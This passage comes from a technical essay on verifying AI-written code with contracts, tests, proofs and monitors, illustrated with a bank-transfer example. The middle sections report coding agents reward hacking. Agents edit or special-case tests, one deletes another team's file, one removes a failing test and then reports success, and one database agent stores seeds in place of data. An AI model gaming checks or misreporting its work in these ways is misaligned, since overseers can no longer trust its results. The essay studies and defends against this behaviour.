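Comparing a contract with a reference can show that the contract is too strict, but it can't reveal a mistake that both share, and a mismatch may be counted against the contract when the reference is wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references from their 762 problems, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. Eleven model-written contracts did require this and so failed to match. After the researchers corrected the reference, ten of the eleven matched it.

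Nair and colleagues describe a similar defect in the reference for a function that calculates a triangle's area. The formula nests its conditions so that it restricts the result only when the base is 0. For a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3, it would accept an area of 999.

### Comparing independent versions

A new request usually comes without a reference contract, so some systems produce several versions of the specification and check whether they agree.

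*Clover* (2023) compares a function's code, its contract and its docstring, a comment that describes the function in English. Dafny checks that the code satisfies the contract. To check that the contract isn't too weak, a language model writes new code from the contract alone, and the system tests whether the new code does the same thing as the original. A model also writes new docstrings to compare with the original. The function passes only if every comparison succeeds.

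This should catch a contract that specifies almost nothing, because the model would have too little information to recreate the code. But a model can fill gaps with sensible guesses. Given Lahiri's two assertions, it would probably write a function that keeps the original order, although neither assertion requires this. If the original code kept the order too, the gap would go unnoticed. The comparisons also can't catch a misunderstanding that affects all three versions, such as when the code, the contract and the docstring all keep one copy of each number.

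Taking a vote among many specifications has the same weakness, because a model often repeats its mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HumanEval. A function should return the largest position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for it. Five were correct, but eight had the same error of always allowing −1, so a vote would choose the wrong specification.

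One way to check a specification is to have the model write it in two different languages, which a program invents for each task. The program cuts ten draft specifications into fragments, which become the building blocks of the languages. It chooses the cuts so that the same draft has a different structure in each language, which should make it harder for the model to repeat a mistake in both. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver can prove it equivalent to one in the other language.

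The researchers tested the method on HumanEval+ and on LiveCodeBench, which has more complex problems. Among the accepted specifications that allowed the correct outputs, the method's specifications rejected more faulty programs than those of the best alternative:

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected, two languages | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| Faulty programs rejected, best alternative | 92.8% | 78.3% |
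| Tasks with an accepted specification, two languages | 29.8% | 8.8% |

The drawback of this reliability is that the method accepts no specification for most tasks (last row), so a person still has to write or check one.

Using two languages also only partly solves the problem of repeated mistakes, because a misreading that comes from the request itself can appear in any language. On HumanEval+, when two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time, compared with 21.9% for specifications in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was 10.1% for the same language and 5.7% for different languages.

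Disagreement between the languages can reveal gaps in a task's description. One HumanEval task is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The description doesn't say what the answer should be when the word to look for is empty. Eight of the model's ten specifications in one language required "false" for this case, while all ten in the other required "true". Both readings are reasonable, so the person who wanted the function would need to decide which one is right.

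### Asking about the cases that matter

Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced TiCoder, a system that finds such questions automatically. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the person the test that divides the candidates most evenly, since either answer will eliminate many of them. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

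`min(p, f) / max(p, f)`

Imagine five candidates for removing duplicates. Three keep one copy of each number, and two drop every number that occurs more than once. TiCoder would score two possible tests like this:

| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] gives [1,2,3] | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |

Every candidate passes the first test, so it can't rule any out, and TiCoder shows the person the second test instead. The person answers that [1,2,3,4] is wrong, and TiCoder discards the three programs that return it. The person can also answer that the function has no defined result for an input, and then TiCoder discards nothing.

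Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested whether answering questions about tests helps programmers judge AI-written code. They recruited 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. For each task, a model had produced four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Without TiCoder, participants judged the programs correctly 40% of the time. When they used TiCoder to answer two yes-or-no questions about tests first, this rose to 84%, and they reported much less mental effort.

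This is a large improvement from two quick questions, though each percentage comes from only about 15 judgements. Part of the improvement may have come from less reading, because correct answers left participants with three or four programs instead of five. The tasks were also short functions, and people may find it much harder to say what a large system should do in a particular case.

The form of the question also mattered. When participants had to write the expected output themselves, they judged the programs correctly 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for the list [1,2,4,6] correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the model had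 suggested 3, some people might have approved that too.

If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. The researchers therefore recommend letting people skip a question when they aren't sure. They also ran a larger experiment in which a computer used a reference solution to answer every question correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems that models solved at the first attempt rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users would presumably gain less, because they sometimes make mistakes.

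TiCoder can't detect a misunderstanding that all the candidates share. If every program keeps the original order, no test will distinguish them on that point, and the person will never learn that order was a choice. A tool that looked for disagreements between contracts could find this choice, because Lahiri's postcondition accepts [4,3,1] for the input [1,2,3,2,4], while the stricter contract that compares whole lists rejects it. The tool could then ask the person whether [4,3,1] is acceptable. The final contract would have to accept it as a correct output if the person says yes, or reject it as a mutant if the person says no.

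## Do the checks still hold when an AI agent can edit them?

Suppose the person has rejected [4,3,1], so the final contract for removing duplicates requires the original order. The contract is usually an ordinary file in the project, so an AI agent working on the code can often edit it, along with the tests and the settings that turn checks on. The agent may misunderstand the request and write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the check. Or it may understand the request but weaken the check, or write code that passes it without doing what the person wanted, because its instructions or training reward passing.

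### One misreading in both the code and the check

In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) had an agent write a small inventory program, a model of it in TLA+ and a proof in Lean. Eisele warns that when one agent writes all three, the same misunderstanding can appear in the code, the model and the theorem.

The share of requests that end in a wrong program with a passing check is

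`P(code is wrong) × P(check makes the same mistake, if the code is wrong)`

Suppose a model misreads 10% of requests when it writes the code and 10% when it writes the check. If these mistakes were independent, misread code would pass its check in at most 10% × 10% = 1% of requests. If the check always repeated the code's mistake, this would happen in 10% of requests, and the check would catch no misreadings.

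Real models fall between these extremes. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, two wrong specifications in the same language shared a mistake about a quarter of the time on one benchmark and a tenth on the other. In those cases, comparing the two specifications could not have revealed the shared mistake.

Even if a different model writes the check, it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 come from different companies, but both treated "11" as a repeated letter in Prasetya and colleagues' study. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that adding three model judges trained on similar data may reduce random errors but do little about a behaviour that all three reward.

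What a check's author knows may matter more than which model writes the check. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, example tests written by the same model caught none of the faulty functions when the model had only a short request, and all of them when it had the full rules. A second agent that reads only "remove duplicates" will probably also assume the usual meaning, which is to keep one copy of each number. A person who says that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4] adds information that neither agent had.

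### Tests that contradict the task

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task. It is hard to measure on ordinary coding tasks, because a program that passes the tests may be a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that no program can pass while following the written task. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks and uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as [1,3,5] for `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])`. In the other, the tests require two different answers for the same input.

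The instructions told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore counted as cheating. These are the rates for GPT-5, the strongest model in the study:

| Source of the tasks | One wrong answer | Two contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (349 issues in real projects) | 76% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench (103 contest problems) | 2.9% | 1% |

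Some agents changed the tests despite the instructions. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that behaved differently when a test was running.

The wording of the instructions affected cheating much more on the contest problems than on the real projects. On the contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, with no mention that a test might be flawed, compared with 1% under stricter instructions. On the real projects, the looser instructions raised its rate only from 54% to 66%.

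Some of this may be confusion rather than cheating. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program use the new names for two database settings, but a test passed only if the old name took priority. The agent gave the old name priority and explained that this kept the program compatible with older code. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. In a real project, the test might be right and the description out of date.

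### How often newer agents cheat

GPT-5 is now an old model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

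| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-5's 76% and Astra's 0.8% come from different tests, so the drop doesn't measure progress. Gray Swan's tasks don't force agents to choose between cheating and failing, and Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly. Its definition includes crossing boundaries as well as tampering with the scoring (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

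Even at the lowest rate, a company with 1,000 runs a day would have about eight that included cheating, if that rate carried over to its own work.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent removed a failing test that it was supposed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

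Agents that work in teams can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and still 34% among those that saw an AI reviewer reject it. A team that catches a cheat should therefore keep it out of the record that other agents read.

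### The database that stored no values

An agent can also defeat a check without editing it. In November 2026, the newsletter Gradient Flow retold a story from a talk by UC Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica about a coding agent that made a simple database roughly six times faster by no longer storing the data. The original account is in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote.

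The researchers' system, Jitskit, uses AI agents to build key-value stores, which are databases that keep one value under each key. After about 12 attempts without progress, the store's speed jumped. This surprised a human reviewer, who inspected the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed, a number that determines everything the generator produces. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on every read.

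In the paper's example specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take 25 GB, which exceeds the 8 GB memory limit. The seeds would take only 4 GB.

The correctness check was `get(k) = last_put(k)`, meaning that a read returns whatever a client last wrote under that key. Every read in the benchmark satisfied it because the values all came from a formula that the agent could work out. But the program doesn't satisfy it for every value a client might write. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values of 100 bytes and only 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, so no program could recover them all from a seed. An attempt to prove the rule for all values would have failed.

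A contract that would have caught the shortcut states the range of values and adds durability:

*For every key k and every 100-byte value v, after a client writes v under k, reading k returns v until the next write to k, even if the database restarts in between.*

A test of this contract needs values that the program can't predict:

```python
value = secrets.token_bytes(100)
store.put(key, value)
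store.restart()
assert store.get(key) == value
```

The first line generates 100 random bytes, and the test keeps its own copy to compare with the result. Liu and colleagues recommend both unpredictable values and restarts. A restart alone could miss the problem, because a program that saved its seeds to disk could recalculate the benchmark's values afterwards.

Jitskit also has an auditor agent that periodically reads the code, looks for shortcuts and adds tests to block them. In one run, it found three shortcuts and accounted for about 1% of the run's $79 cost. Some faults still got through. One finished design discards data in a situation that, according to a comment in its code, "should be extremely rare". Liu and colleagues think catching such cases will probably take formal verification or stronger invariant checks.

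### Which changes to a contract are safe?

Requirements change, so contracts sometimes have to change too. A new contract honours the old one if it demands no more of callers and promises no less. This substitution rule, a form of what programmers call the Liskov substitution principle, means that code written for the old contract will still work. With P for preconditions and Q for postconditions, both of these statements must hold for all values:

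```
P_old → P_new
P_old and Q_new → Q_old
```

The original contract for `withdraw` is:

```
P_old:  0 < amount ≤ old balance
Q_old:  new balance = old balance − amount
```

Suppose an agent adds `amount ≤ 500` to the precondition. The first statement fails for a balance of 800 and a withdrawal of 600, because the old contract allowed that call and the new one forbids it. A caller that makes this withdrawal now violates the contract, even though its code hasn't changed.

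Now suppose the agent keeps the precondition but weakens the postcondition to `new balance ≤ old balance`. For a withdrawal of 200 from a balance of 300, the old contract allows only a new balance of 100. The new one also allows 98, 0 and 300, so `withdraw` could overcharge the customer, empty the account or pay out 200 without reducing the balance. The second statement fails. An agent trying to pass the check has a good reason to make this edit, because the function with the unwanted charge of 2 fails the old postcondition but satisfies the new one.

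Other edits are safe. The bank might want `withdraw` to accept requests for more than the balance and leave the account unchanged:

```
P_new:  amount > 0
Q_new:  if amount ≤ old balance, then new balance = old balance − amount
        otherwise, new balance = old balance
```

The new precondition is weaker than the old one. The postcondition differs from the old one only for calls that the old contract forbade, which is why the second statement of the rule includes `P_old`. The change does not affect existing callers.

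An SMT solver can check edits like these automatically by searching for a counterexample. A team could accept the edits that still satisfy the old contract and send the rest to a person with the counterexample. A reviewer can judge an example such as "withdrawing 200 from 300 may now leave 98" much more easily than a pair of formulas.

The person still has to decide whether to accept an edit that breaks the rule, because the edit may be right. For example, the bank may want a limit of 500 to reduce fraud. Comparing contracts also can't detect changes made elsewhere, such as a compiler setting that turns the checks off or a test generator that no longer produces the difficult inputs. The files containing the compiler settings and test generator need the same protection as the contract.

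### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

The simplest defence is to let agents read the tests but not change them. Zhong and colleagues found that this worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and preserved the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. Read-only access doesn't stop an agent from writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, probably because tests contain details that the written task leaves out. An intent contract can address this problem by giving the agent the general rule while the test inputs stay hidden.

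Hidden tests also catch honest mistakes. *SpecBench* (2026) compares the scores of AI-built programs on visible and hidden tests. One program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. But deliberate exploits were rare, and many more failures came from features that worked separately but failed together. In a database task, for example, an agent wrote code for each kind of query, but the code couldn't handle a query that combined several kinds.

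Just knowing that a hidden test exists can change what an agent does. danluu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search program and tuned it heavily to a public benchmark. After being warned that there was also a hidden benchmark, the agent made its improvements more general.

Another defence is to let the agent stop and ask for human help. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option takes little effort to add, so it seems worth including even though it doesn't work well for every model.

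A second model was less reliable at detecting cheating on the real projects, where detection was most needed. Claude models detected 42–65% of the cheating there, compared with 86–89% on contest problems.

A person who must approve contract changes can catch cases that these defences miss, but only if they have time to think about each change. They are more likely to have that time for contracts than for code, since a contract can stay the same while an agent rewrites the program many times.

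### Repairing a proof without changing the theorem

A change to verified code often breaks its proof, even if the new code is correct. Suppose an agent rewrites the Dafny function `Max` to go through the list from the end instead of the beginning. The old invariant concerns the elements before position i, and the new loop needs one about the elements from i onwards:

```dafny
// before
invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> numbers[k] <= m
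// after
invariant forall k :: i <= k < |numbers| ==> numbers[k] <= m
```

The agent also has to adjust the range of i and the `decreases` line. No person needs to review these edits, because Dafny checks them and the contract hasn't changed. But the agent could also make verification succeed by deleting the postcondition that no element is larger than m. Dafny would then accept a function that returned any number in the list.

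To prevent this, a tool can keep the approved theorem where the agent can't edit it and check that the new proof still proves it. Comparator, the extra checker that Keles mentions, does this for Lean. The tool also has to reject any axioms that people haven't approved and compare the definitions the theorem uses, as well as its wording. Otherwise, if the theorem says that the result satisfies `MaxCorrect`, an agent could leave that sentence alone and redefine `MaxCorrect` to accept everything.

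If the theorem stays fixed, agents can safely make much bolder changes to the code. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly optimised the compression library lean-zip. If a change broke the proof that decompression restores the original data, the project couldn't accept it until the proof worked again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust, though other libraries were faster still. The database agent's trick would not have worked here, because the theorem covers all data below a size limit, not just the benchmark's files.

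A proof of correctness doesn't cover speed, however. *The engine knew the row numbers* (Foma, 2026) discusses a verified database engine, also built by agents, that gives correct answers on every database but gets some of its speed from the way a benchmark numbers its rows.

Lorica doesn't report what the proof repairs cost. For small programs, Serbanuta and colleagues' typical cost of $1.20 per proof suggests that 50 changes to one function would cost roughly $60, even if the agent reused nothing. Proofs about compiled programs may be harder to maintain because they are much longer and a small edit to the source code can change instructions in many places.

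### When the protected contract is wrong

Suppose the bank does charge 2 for withdrawals over 100, and the person who approved the contract forgot about it. The function that takes the charge is correct, but it fails the postcondition. An agent that can't edit the contract is in the same position as the agents in ImpossibleBench, because no honest program can both take the charge and pass the check. If the agent is told only to make the check pass, it will probably remove the charge.

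The substitution rule doesn't help with this. The corrected contract requires a withdrawal of 200 from 300 to leave 98, while the old one required it to leave 100, so the correction breaks the rule. A team that rejected every edit that breaks the rule would never fix the mistake. The agent therefore needs a way to report that the contract looks wrong, and a person needs the authority to change it.

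Eisele recommends keeping important rules in the checks that run on every change, because the next agent may never read the conversation that produced the code. This also preserves mistakes. If the contract contains only `balance = old balance - amount`, a later agent can't tell whether the bank ruled out withdrawal charges or nobody thought of them. The agent would know if there were a short note beside the contract, such as "no charge on any withdrawal, agreed with the bank".

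## Which check suits which requirement, and how do they combine?

A bank that has decided whether withdrawals carry a charge still has to choose how to enforce the decision. The approved postcondition can run as an assertion on live withdrawals, serve as the oracle in a property-based test, or become a theorem. A rule about the order of events can go into a monitor. All four methods depend on the contract being right, but they differ in most other ways:

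| | Runtime assertion | Runtime monitor | Property-based test | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions covered | calls that happen while the check is on | event sequences that happen while the monitor is on | runs on generated inputs | every run that the precondition and the proof's assumptions allow |
| When it finds a fault | during the faulty call | at the event that breaks the rule, or when a deadline passes | before release | before release |
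| What a failure shows | a real call that broke the contract | a real trace that broke the rule | a small input that breaks the property | a bug, a weak or missing invariant, or a solver limit |
| Main cost | computing time on live calls | computing time, plus code to report each event | good properties and a good generator | a fuller contract, invariants and proof repairs |
| One measured cost | 0.3% slowdown for C++'s hardened library | 7.9 times the running time for tests in the median Java project | $5.56 per bug report from an AI agent | $1.20 for a typical proof about a contest problem |
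| Taken on trust, besides the contract | the check is switched on | every event arrives, in the right order | the generator reaches the inputs that matter | the proof checker and everything below the verified code |

The overheads were measured on very different programs and aren't directly comparable. For example, the Java figure is for 160 rules at once, and a monitor with one rule should add far less overhead.

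When an assertion, monitor or test fails, it produces a concrete case, such as a withdrawal of 200 from a balance of 300 that left 98. A person can use the case to decide whether the code or the contract is wrong. A failed proof is harder to interpret because the verifier also rejects correct code when an invariant is missing or the solver runs out of time.

Running the same postcondition as a property-based test is an easy way to narrow this down. If an input fails, the code has a bug or the contract is wrong. If thousands pass, a missing invariant is more likely, though the fault may just be rare. A second proof, that the statement is false, can sometimes settle which it is. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes AI agents that translate the standard Python interpreter into Lean and prove statements about it. If a statement turns out to be false, the agents prove that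 it is false.

Some requirements need no contract. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program. Memory safety is universal, and a language such as Rust can enforce it by refusing to compile code that might violate it. "Every voter can only vote once" is specific to a voting program, so somebody has to write it down.

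### A money-transfer service

Suppose a bank asks an AI agent for a service that moves money between accounts. It has five requirements, all specific to this program:

| Requirement | Main check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer never changes the total amount of money | proof | nightly total of all accounts |
| No balance goes below zero | constraint in the live database | proof about the transfer function |
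| The service applies a retried transfer once | property-based test with retries and crashes | monitor on live requests |
| Replies arrive within 200 milliseconds | monitor with a timer | load test before release |
| Error messages are clear | people who read the messages | |

The agent writes this function:

```python
def transfer(balances, source, target, amount):
    source_balance = balances[source]
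    target_balance = balances[target]
    balances[source] = source_balance - amount
    balances[target] = target_balance + amount
```

The precondition is that both accounts exist, the amount is positive and the source account holds at least that much. The function creates money when a customer transfers from an account to itself, even though it looks right. If Ann's account holds 100 and she sends 30 to the same account, the function first sets the balance to 70 and then to 130.

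Conservation of money suits a proof because it depends only on arithmetic. Let s and t be the starting balances and a the amount. The verifier has two cases to consider:

```
source ≠ target:  (s − a) + (t + a) = s + t    true
source = target:  s + a = s                    false, because a > 0
```

A property-based test finds the same fault if the generator often picks the same account twice. With three accounts, a third of the inputs have this repeat. With a million accounts, one input in a million does, so 100 inputs would almost certainly miss the fault. An assertion would catch it the first time a customer made a transfer from an account to itself.

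The second requirement is also easy to prove if nothing else changes the balances during the call, since the precondition guarantees that s − a is at least 0. Suppose instead that two transfers of 80 from an account holding 100 run at the same time. Both calls read 100, pass the check that the balance covers 80, and set the balance to 20. The recipients gain 160 in total, but the sender loses only 80.

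No balance went below zero, so a check for overdrawn accounts would pass. The extra 80 shows up only in the total of all the accounts. The bank can prevent this with a database transaction, which makes the reading and writing a single step that other transfers can't interrupt. The second transfer then fails because only 20 is left in the account. A database constraint that rejects negative balances protects the account even from code that skips the precondition.

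The third requirement concerns several calls. The customer's app attaches a unique key to each transfer, and the service stores the keys it has handled. If the service crashes after it moves the money but before it stores the key, the retry moves the money again. A property-based test can look for this failure by generating sequences of requests, retries and crashes. In the live system, a monitor with one small state machine per key can check the same requirement.

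"Applied once" combines two rules. The service must not apply a transfer twice, which is a safety property that a monitor can check. It must also apply the transfer eventually, but a monitor can't detect a violation of that rule unless the rule sets a deadline. The bank still has to decide what should happen when a second request has the same key but a different amount.

The 200-millisecond limit needs a monitor because the delay depends on the network, the processor and how busy the service is. Engineers can prove time limits for some simple control systems, but a web service shares its hardware and network with too much else for such a proof. An assertion at the end of `transfer` would miss any time the request spent in a queue, so the monitor should start its timer when the request reaches the service. It will still miss delays on the way to and from the customer. Late replies also affect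 the third requirement, since an app that gets no reply will usually try again.

None of the four methods can check whether an error message is clear. An assertion can require that a message state the amount and contain fewer than 120 characters, but "Transfer of 80.00 failed: E4012 LEDGER_PRECOND" passes even though it is unclear. Clarity depends on what the reader understands, which the program's state doesn't record. A language model could flag the worst messages, though its score would be another interpretation. A better test is to show the message to some customers and count how many know what to do next.

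### One contract in several checks

The first requirement fits in a short function:

```python
def conserved(before, after):
    return sum(before.values()) == sum(after.values())
```

A property-based test can use it directly:

```python
names = st.sampled_from(["Ann", "Bo", "Cy"])

@given(names, names, st.integers(1, 100))
def test_transfer(source, target, amount):
    before = {"Ann": 100, "Bo": 100, "Cy": 100}
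    after = dict(before)
    transfer(after, source, target, amount)
    assert conserved(before, after)
```

Hypothesis should shrink the failure to a transfer of 1 from Ann to Ann. In Dafny or Verus, the same condition becomes an ensures clause.

A live service with ten million accounts can't add up every balance on each transfer. It can compare the combined balance of the two accounts before and after the transfer, which takes a few operations and still catches the transfer from Ann to Ann. This check misses the two simultaneous transfers if each call compares only the values it read and wrote. The bank can also run `conserved` on all the accounts each night, after adjusting for deposits and withdrawals.

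Conservation is a weak contract, because it also holds if the money goes to the wrong person. A fuller contract requires the source to lose the amount, the target to gain it and every other balance to stay the same. Transfers from an account to itself then need their own rule, since one balance can't end up both lower and higher. The bank could forbid such transfers in the precondition or specify that they change nothing. Every check then has to use the new contract, or the test and the live assertion may enforce different rules.

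The same approach works for existing libraries. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe how their agent tested NumPy's generator for the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. Rounding errors sometimes made the function return negative ones. A program that uses the function could enforce the same rule with `assert sample > 0`.

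The agent also wrote a test that couldn't fail, because it had wrapped the whole test in code that caught every error. It found the problem when it reviewed its own work, and the corrected test exposed a bug. Before relying on a shared contract, a team can plant a fault and confirm that each check reports it.

Live failures can improve the earlier checks. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) recommends treating any bug that escapes a random test as a bug in the test's generator. The programmer changes the generator to find this bug and related ones before fixing the code. For the bank, the generator could more often choose the same account twice. matklad also expects some bugs to escape even good tests, which is a reason to keep runtime checks on.

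### Comparisons on the same bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways for language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automatic tools detect. The researchers found that the simplest method worked best.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, identifies the two best methods as code review, in which a model reads the code and looks for flaws, and informal proof, in which it tries to argue that the code is correct and treats any gap in the argument as a possible bug. The benchmark contained 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed:

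| Method | Rules supplied | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | none | 11 of 21 |
| Informal proof | none | 8 of 21 |
| Informal proof | the invariants the code should satisfy | 21 of 21 |

Proof found every bug when it had written rules to check against, but did slightly worse than ordinary review without them. This strongly supports writing contracts, but the last row probably overstates what a team could expect with new code. The bugs were already known, so it was possible to supply exactly the invariants they broke, whereas a team has to write its invariants before it knows where the bugs are.

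A successful informal proof gives weaker assurance than a proof in Lean or Dafny, because no kernel checks its steps. Informal proofs work well for finding bugs, because a person or a program can confirm each reported bug separately.

The method also found faults in tools that programmers trust. Claude wrote a five-line Rust program that reads memory after releasing it, which the compiler is supposed to prevent. The fault had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Informal proofs also exposed over 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

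Random testing is still useful alongside AI review. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to find bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli generates random JavaScript programs, while BigSleep uses a language model to review new code each day and write a test case for any bug it finds. From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix and Fuzzilli found 37.

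Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. Groß thinks this method underestimates the overlap, and separate experiments on bugs reported since 2023 found about 60%. Either way, each tool found many bugs that the other didn't, and Groß recommends using both. The comparison leaves out cost because Google hadn't tuned either system to find bugs cheaply.

### Proving a simple version and testing the real one

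A program written for speed is often hard to prove correct, so Amazon's engineers wrote two versions of Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. One is a simple model and the other is fast production code in Rust. They proved properties of the model, first in Dafny and later in Lean. One property is that a single applicable "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. They then generated random rules and requests, ran both versions on them and compared the answers.

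Craig Disselkoen and colleagues reported in 2024 that work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs in the component that checks rules for mistakes, and that random testing exposed another 21 in various parts of Cedar. The proofs cover every input to the model, but only the tests connect the model to the code that customers use. Both checks would miss a fault in the Rust version that no generated input triggers.

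An earlier Amazon project checked ShardStore, a storage program inside the company's S3 cloud storage service, without a full proof. In 2021, James Bornholt and colleagues described how they had split ShardStore's correctness into separate properties and chosen a tool for each. To check stored data, they wrote simple reference models. For example, the model for ShardStore's complicated index on disk was little more than a hash table, which finds a value by its key.

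Property-based tests ran random sequences of operations on both versions, and some tests added crashes. Other tools explored the orders in which simultaneous operations could happen, a check that would expose the bank's two transfers of 80. The work kept 16 issues from reaching customers. Engineers also used the reference models in place of the real components in ordinary tests, so they had a practical reason to keep the models up to date.

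AI agents can now apply Cedar's method to a large existing program. In Andrews and Zhang's project, an agent copies a CPython function into Lean line by line, then runs the copy and the real function on at least 50,000 difficult inputs. The agent tries to prove something about the copy only if the two agree. A second agent reviews the result. By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

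The first round of proofs was much less useful. The agents had proved at least one thing about every function, but fewer than half of the functions reviewed were accepted. One theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which also holds for a function that always crashes. The reviewing agent therefore had to consider whether a broken version of the function would satisfy the same theorem. In one file, it accepted none of the 142 functions at first and 135 after five rounds.

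Some strong theorems were wrong about real Python because the copy they were proved about was inaccurate. The copy of the JSON encoder, which turns data into text, assumed that the computer could always supply more memory. Andrews and Zhang therefore also run each accepted statement on the real interpreter, which exposed several valid proofs of false claims about Python. If a statement turns out to be wrong, they withdraw it and everything that depended on it.

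### PDD Kit

In November 2026, Microsoft Research and GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, introduced a tool that combines proofs and tests for everyday programming. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) calls the approach proof-driven development. The tool reads a team's code and asks about decisions the team hasn't made. It records the answers in a document called an intent artifact, which two reviewers must approve.

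PDD Kit turns as much of this document as it can into Verus contracts, and an agent has to write code that Verus can prove correct. If the formal rules contradict each other, the conflict goes back to the team. The tool checks the remaining requirements with tests, and a language model looks for gaps. For the bank, Verus could check that money is conserved, while the behaviour of an outside payment library would need tests.

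PDD Kit labels each result "formal verification" if Verus has checked a proof, or "empirical verification" if the tool ran the code and observed what it did. The labels matter because a single green tick for the whole service would not show whether a property was proved for every transfer or tested on a few hundred.

Lavaee and colleagues warn against "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves something that rules out almost nothing. In Vempaty and colleagues' experiment, for example, most of the programs that Dafny accepted had no postcondition. PDD Kit guards against this by having people approve the intent before the proof begins. However, they approve it in plain language and the proof uses the formal version, so a translation mistake could still get through.

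PDD Kit is a prototype. Its process diagram shows people spending more time on planning and much less on review, but according to the caption, these proportions are illustrative, not measured. The best evidence for its separate parts comes from other work. Serbanuta and colleagues showed that a current model can prove small Rust programs correct at low cost, and the TiCoder study found that answering two questions about behaviour helped 15 programmers judge short functions. Neither result shows whether two busy reviewers would notice a missing rule in the plan for a whole payment service.
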